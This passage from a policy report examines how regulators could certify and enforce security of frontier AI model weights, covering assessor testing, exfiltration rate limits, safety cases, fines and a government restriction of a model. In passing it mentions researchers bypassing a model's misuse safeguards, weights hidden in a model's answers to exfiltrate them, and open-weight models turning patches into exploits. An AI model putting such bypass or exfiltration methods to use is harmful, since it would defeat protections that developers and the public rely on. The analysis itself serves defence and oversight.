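Assessors could reduce this risk by leaving their notes on the developer's site, working in pairs and testing the defences with a worthless file, so that they never handle the weights. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows only people with its highest level of vetting to enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. Visiting inspectors could work under escort, though a developer's escort could steer them away from problems.

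### Testing the assessors

An assessor's skill is easier to measure than a developer's security. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested six commercial services that scan online shops for security flaws and certify those that pass. Shops that accept payment cards need such scans to keep their accounts with banks.

The researchers built a working online shop and planted 35 flaws in it. A remote scanner could be expected to detect 29 of them, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered a scan, fixed only what the scanner required, and repeated this until they received a certificate. Then they counted the remaining flaws.

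| Price of the service | Approved by the card industry's council? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 a year, and a $495 service using the same scanner | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while it still sent login details over an unencrypted connection. Some also found serious flaws and ignored them. All six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which should have been an automatic failure, but only two required a fix. Five of the six broke the industry's scanning guidelines.

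Rahaman and colleagues suggest that scanners may be lenient because a strict one may lose customers who are tired of failing. Paying more did not guarantee a stricter assessment, since the most expensive service was no better at finding flaws than some cheaper ones.

The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping and payment websites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan but could not confirm it. The sites' banks may also have failed to check the scan reports.

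The study has limited relevance to AI developers because it tested automated scanners rather than human experts, covered only six services, and left out the on-site audits that the largest merchants need. But the flaws were known, and there were published guidelines for finding them. Assessors looking for unknown weaknesses that a state might exploit would have a harder task, and accreditation would not guarantee that they could do it well.

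A regulator could use the same method to choose its assessors. It could build a small copy of a developer's network, plant flaws in it and count how many each candidate team found. The best scanner in the study found 72% of the planted flaws. If a team with that success rate found ten real flaws at a developer, it would probably have missed about four. This estimate holds only if real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones.

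The regulator would have to keep changing the test. The card industry's council told the researchers that it regularly updated its tests and that stopping scanners from gaming them was a priority. It also warns or removes scanners after customers complain.

### What an inspector could measure

The small number of frontier developers makes much closer supervision possible than in other industries. Placing a permanent team of 20 at each of five developers would take 100 people, whereas CMMC needed thousands of assessors. Resident inspectors could watch how staff behave on ordinary days and test the defences all year, so a developer could not rely on preparing for one visit every three years. However, the inspectors might become too friendly with the people they inspect. Rotating them between developers would help, but each move would spread knowledge of one company's defences.

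Inspectors could also measure some security properties directly, without having to judge whether a plan is adequate.

| Property | How to measure it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How fast data can leave | Try to send a worthless file faster than the hardware limit allows | Theft on a portable drive |
| Number of copies of the weights | Search the developer's storage and compare the result with its records | A copy on a machine that nobody searched |
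| Number of people with access | Read the permissions from the system itself | Whether one of those people is a spy |
| Time taken to notice an intruder | Send in testers without warning | Intruders with better methods than the testers |

The limit on outgoing data is the most promising of these because, unlike most other defences, it works even if nobody notices the attack. Thiergart and colleagues describe several ways to keep the limit low without stopping useful work, such as summarising results inside the protected area or removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer.

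A thief could still hide pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output for this. The check is meant to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which would help a developer move from SL3 towards SL4. An assessor could report how many days a theft would take, which is easier to verify than a general claim to be at SL4.

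Keeping the weights in only a few places would make all these measurements easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this for AI treaties, under which one country would need to check another's security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware that controls access to the weights could support such checks. Both ideas would also suit a domestic regulator, although the hardware is still at an early stage.

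An inspector can count how many people have access to the weights, but the regulator must still choose the limit. RAND's experts disagreed about what it should be. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

### An argument instead of a checklist

A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, could combine these kinds of evidence. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states any assumptions. An assessor then looks for the weakest part of the argument.

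For SL4, the main claim might be that 100 specialists with a year and $10 million would probably fail to steal the weights. The developer would have to show this separately for theft over the network, by an employee, through a supplier and by physical entry. For the network, it might argue as follows:

1. The weights take up 2 terabytes and exist in one protected location.
2. Hardware limits outgoing data to 63 kilobytes per second, so a theft would take about a year.
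3. Staff would notice a theft within a month, because they caught 19 of 20 practice attempts in that time.
4. No attacker can bypass the hardware limit without entering the building.

A red team could test the fourth statement, which is an assumption, by trying to get past the limit. If the team succeeded, the whole network argument would fail for a reason everyone could see. A checklist might have recorded only that a limiter was present.

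This approach also lets developers use different defences to achieve the same result, which matters because methods change quickly. It makes gaps easier to notice, too, because a developer with no evidence about its suppliers would have to leave that part of the argument empty or write something unconvincing.

Safety arguments can still become paper compliance. The developer writes the argument and has an incentive to make it persuasive, so the developer may leave out an attack it can't counter. A reviewer also needs more skill to judge an argument than to complete a checklist. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years trying to understand Microsoft's GCC High and still could not judge its overall security.

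In Herley's analysis, a successful attack will expose a developer's mistaken belief that attackers cannot do something, but no observation will reveal a mistaken belief that they can. The developer may therefore pay for an unnecessary defence forever. To get better arguments from developers, a regulator should ask them to list the things they believe attackers cannot do, and have red teams concentrate on those.

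### Levels that weaken as attackers gain AI tools

RAND describes attackers partly by their number and budget. AI lets the same number of people do more with the same budget, so a developer needs better defences each year to stay at the same security level. The safeguards RAND listed in 2024 reflect what experts then thought each kind of attacker could do.

AI has since become much better at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in its tests in April 2026. Developers of closed models can at least monitor users and block attackers, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

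AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested, kept pace with a leading closed model until step 11 and then stalled. A full-length run cost about $46. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

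Software updates provide more direct evidence of the danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a later open-weight model, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This was possible because Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before they release it to users. The model did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest category of attacker. An attacker would still need to get someone to click on a link.

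A company that installed every Firefox update on the day of release would still have been vulnerable to these attacks for a time, and one that followed the electric grid's update schedule could remain vulnerable for another 70 days. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks (Uren, 2026).

AI also helps defenders. Frontier developers have the strongest models first, so they can use them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have similar tools. They have a few months to do this before open-weight models catch up. This head start is less useful against a state that has its own strong models or has stolen someone else's.

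A three-year certificate, as under CMMC, would last at least five times as long as the gap AISI measured. By the time it expired, attackers could have free access to tools far better than any the original red team had used. Shorter certificates would help, but a sudden advance like the one in April 2026 could still make them outdated before they expired. A regulator could instead require a new test whenever an open-weight model became clearly better at hacking than the tools used in the last test.

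## Whether a mandated level could be enforced

A regulator could probably make frontier developers adopt particular security controls, but getting them to reach SL4 or SL5 would be harder. The fines in the leading US proposal are small compared with the cost of the strongest protection. An order to stop training or releasing models would be a much stronger penalty, but a government that depends on a developer may be willing to enforce one only briefly.

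### How often regulators use their powers

Regulators of other industries have several ways to punish weak security, and they seldom use the harshest ones.

| Sanction | Who can use it | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of contracts or authorisation | FedRAMP can suspend a cloud service, and the government can end a contractor's clearance for classified work | Apparently rare; FedRAMP approved GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts |
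| Fraud suits | The Justice Department can sue contractors that knowingly lack required controls | Rare; nine cybersecurity settlements from 2021 to March 2025 |
| Daily fines | Grid regulators can fine a utility more than $1 million per violation per day | Usually far below the maximum; the largest publicly known is $10 million |
| Suspended licences | The NRC can suspend or revoke a nuclear plant's licence | The NRC did not do so after any of the eight failed mock attacks from 2018 to 2025 |
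| Public naming | The US health department lists data breaches that affect more than 500 people, and the NRC publishes its enforcement actions | Routine in those two industries; the grid's regulators stopped publishing CIP cases in 2020 |

The threat of losing government work is effective only if a company wants the work, and a developer with mostly private customers may not.

Public naming works best where customers care about trust and can switch providers. Patients have a direct reason to care when a hospital loses their records. An AI developer's customers may worry less about stolen weights, because the theft need not expose their data.

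Some regimes also punish individuals. People who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison, as can those who wilfully break health privacy rules. A law on model weights could make it a crime for an executive to sign a security statement they know is false, so that the penalty could not be treated as a business expense.

### When paying is cheaper than complying

Under SAFE-AI, the regime that Mitch and colleagues designed, the heaviest fine would be $10 million plus $5 million a day, capped at 2% of yearly revenue. For a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the cap would be $1 billion, which the fine would reach after 198 days ($10 million + 198 × $5 million).

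The developer might first have 30 days to fix a critical failure, so more than seven months could pass between the inspection and the maximum fine. That fine, $1 billion, is also modest for a company that takes in about $137 million a day, as it equals just over a week's revenue. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of $1.5 billion. California's limit of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes' revenue.

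Few estimates exist of what high security would cost a developer. Nevo put the price of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars, although he wanted the government to build them. If a developer had to spend $20 billion itself, that would equal 20 years of maximum fines. This overstates the cost of security, because the developer needs data centres anyway. But even if the extra protection added only 10%, or $2 billion, it would cost as much as two years of maximum fines.

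Delaying a model could cost more than construction. Suppose a new model would bring in a quarter of the developer's revenue. Holding it back for one month to finish security work would cost about $1 billion in sales, as much as the maximum fine. The SL5 Task Force envisages a six-month switch to SL5. If the model were held back for all six months, the developer would lose more than $6 billion in sales. It might recover some of those sales later, but it would lose others to a rival.

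The developer would also consider the chance that the regulator would detect a violation. If that chance were 50%, the expected fine would be at most $500 million. Better security would also protect the developer's own business. If a theft would cost it $5 billion, and the new defences would cut the chance of one from 15% to 5%, they would save it another $500 million on average. A developer that considered only its own finances, and not the harm to others, would therefore spend up to $1 billion on those defences.

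These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that fines could enforce the cheaper controls. A developer would probably reduce the number of people with access, or install a hardware limit on outgoing data, rather than pay $5 million a day, because either control costs far less than a new facility. Fines at this rate would not make it adopt SL5. Removing the 2% limit would change little, since a full year of daily fines comes to about $1.8 billion.

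### Halting training or deployment

SAFE-AI would also let the regulator stop a developer from training or releasing a frontier model. If an order shut down all of a developer's services, the developer would lose more revenue in eight days than the maximum fine. A long halt would cost more than most security measures, so a credible threat of one could change a developer's behaviour.

A regulator's order would have to address the specific security weakness. Making a developer cut off customers or stop a training run would not protect existing weights on poorly guarded servers. A regulator worried about theft would also need the power to make the developer delete spare copies or move the weights to isolated storage.

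The NRC has the clearest power of this kind, because a nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence. Yet when plants failed mock attacks, it left them to fix the problems. This suggests that a regulator with the power to close a site will still prefer repairs to closure when the site fails a test.

Closing a frontier developer would be harder to justify economically than closing a nuclear site. The NRC's inspection cycle covers roughly 50 sites, so closing one would remove a small part of the industry. If there were five frontier developers, closing one could remove a fifth of the industry or more. A government that uses the developer's models for defence would also weaken itself by closing it, and might fear giving foreign rivals time to catch up. FedRAMP faced a milder version of this problem with GCC High.

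A government is more likely to order a halt if it expects a quick fix and has other models to use in the meantime. A developer that fails to reach SL4 might need years to correct the failure, which makes a halt less likely. A regulator could more credibly threaten to block the release of the developer's next model, since nobody would depend on it yet.

### The Fable 5 restriction

In June 2026 the US government showed that it was willing to cut off one of the world's leading AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

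Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

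The dispute was about misuse rather than theft. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, considered the weakness in the safeguards serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic considered it minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

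Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce.

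The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce cited a 2018 law on emerging technology and a rule on exports that could help foreign military intelligence. But the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A customer sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

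Export law applies more clearly to weights than to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user who sends a question to Fable never sees its weights, whereas an employee who works with them directly probably receives controlled technology. The Commerce Department could therefore have a stronger case for restricting which foreign employees may handle weights. However, export law mainly governs whom a company may give a technology to, so it is a poor substitute for a law that sets how well the company must protect that technology from theft.

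The episode shows that the government can force a leading model offline within hours, without passing a new law or holding a hearing first. It is weaker evidence that the government would do the same to a developer it was on good terms with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

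An informal request may sometimes be enough. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The order against Anthropic probably made such requests harder to refuse.

The two sides also settled quickly. Both wanted to, the government partly because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the US AI industry. Eighteen days was enough time to train a new filter but would not be enough to build an isolated network or screen a whole workforce.

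Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. A security mandate could do this by tying each halt to a specific inspection finding, stating what the developer must fix and allowing an appeal.

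### Regimes that lapse

A developer has less reason to spend billions on compliance if it expects the rules to disappear. The US chemical-plant programme ended in July 2023 even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it. One senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote (Axios, 2023). He later became chair of the committee responsible, which made a revival less likely, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2025).

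The programme's roughly 100 inspectors turned to voluntary work with companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. That work has since shrunk. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) found that CISA had ended most of its on-site security assessments after losing staff. The number of people working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. CISA can no longer require the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites to follow a security plan, and it cannot inspect them or order repairs.

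The lapse also ended a check that companies cannot do themselves, because they cannot see the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA had checked about 500,000 people with access to the sites against the list and found 13 on it. The checks cost about $500,000 a year. GAO therefore recommended a voluntary version, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the idea. Frontier developers could face the same problem if they relied on a government programme to screen staff and it then ended.

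It is unclear how much less secure the plants have become. CISA has not assessed the effects, and GAO could not use the old inspection records because CISA no longer keeps them in a reliable form.

The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments was less drastic, because defence contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and can still face fraud suits, whereas chemical plants no longer have a federal standard to meet under their own programme. But CMMC's future is uncertain, since officials would not rule out cancelling it, according to Jenner & Block.

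Congress let the programme for the chemical industry expire even though the industry wanted it renewed, so industry support does not guarantee that a regime will last. Many defence contractors objected to the cost of CMMC, and the Pentagon itself stopped the assessments. An administration that considers inspections wasteful may end them even if a law requires them.

Legislators could at least give the regime permanent legal authority, as the grid's security regime has. Charging developers for inspections would also protect the regulator from some budget cuts. Neither measure would force a reluctant government to punish violations.

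### Reporting a theft or hiding it

Heavy penalties can give a developer a reason to conceal a theft. Suppose news of a theft would cost it $500 million in lost business, and a hidden theft has a one-in-five chance of becoming public. Hiding the theft would then cost $100 million on average, before any fine. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the fine for concealment exceeded $2 billion, since a one-in-five chance of losing $2.5 billion costs $500 million on average. SAFE-AI's limit on the fine for this developer is $1 billion, half the amount needed.

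Confidential reporting could solve much of the problem. If a developer told only the regulator and spent $50 million on investigations and repairs as a result, reporting would be cheaper than hiding the theft, even without a fine. The public would learn less, but the government could warn other developers and look for the thief. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 breach.

Chemical companies offer some evidence that trust encourages candour. They told GAO that they used to discuss weaknesses openly, without fear of sanctions, with officials they had known for years. They became less open when those officials left. The companies had an interest in praising a lenient regulator, but the grid's regulators also try to encourage candour by keeping their threat-sharing centre separate from enforcement staff.

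Legal protection for developers who report thefts should have limits. If reporting a theft excused every failure behind it, a developer could neglect its defences and avoid punishment by reporting the theft afterwards. A law could reduce a developer's penalty for promptly reporting a theft, while still punishing it for falsely claiming to have certain controls.

Employees can expose what a company hides, as MORSECORP's head of security did. If whistleblowers received the same 15% to 30% share as under US fraud law, they would get $150 million to $300 million from a $1 billion fine. Even a smaller reward might matter at a frontier developer, where employees often own shares that could lose value if they report a violation.

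Employees who report security failures are less useful when the threat is an intelligence service, because they may notice a missing control without knowing that a colleague is a spy. Strict security also limits what each person knows, so fewer employees can tell whether the whole system works. Those who do report need a protected channel to someone with the right clearance, because a public complaint could reveal the weakness to attackers.

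### Liability and insurance

Instead of creating a regulator, legislators could let victims sue a developer whose stolen model caused harm. This would make the developer bear some of the losses it now ignores, and it would leave the choice of defences to the people who know its systems best.

Victims who sued a developer would have trouble proving that an attacker used its model, that the attacker had stolen the model, and that better security would probably have prevented the theft. Microsoft could not establish how hackers had obtained its signing key even with full access to its own systems. An intelligence service would also try to hide its use of stolen weights, so many victims would never know whom to sue. A very large disaster could cost more than the developer could pay.

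Compulsory insurance would help with the last problem. Insurers could also inspect developers and charge less to those with good security, so a developer would benefit from better defences before any theft. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no theft of weights from a developer's own systems had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, so they would have to guess both the chance of a theft and the damage. If they excluded attacks by foreign states, their policies would not cover the main threat.

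Liability and insurance could help enforce a mandate. A court could treat a developer's failed inspection as evidence of negligence, and an insurer could refuse cover until the developer fixed the problem. Liability and insurance would be weak replacements for inspections, because both depend on information about a developer's security that outsiders rarely have.

### Weights in other countries

A national law protects only the weights within that country's jurisdiction. When Anthropic tested the attack demonstration that had led to the Fable order, every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including China's Kimi K2.7. The US government could switch off Fable but not Kimi K2.7. A thief who wanted comparable weights could likewise target the developer with the weakest defences in any country.

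A mandate would still protect a lead over other developers. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap held, good security could keep a new model's hacking abilities from becoming widely available for about that long. The benefit would shrink if foreign developers caught up.

Governments can reach some foreign companies by setting conditions for access to their markets. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. But such conditions give a government little influence over a developer that sells only in its own country or publishes its weights for anyone to download.

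An international agreement could go further, and Anthropic hopes rules for the US industry could become a template for one. Such an agreement would be difficult to enforce because foreign inspectors checking a developer's security could also learn how to steal its weights.
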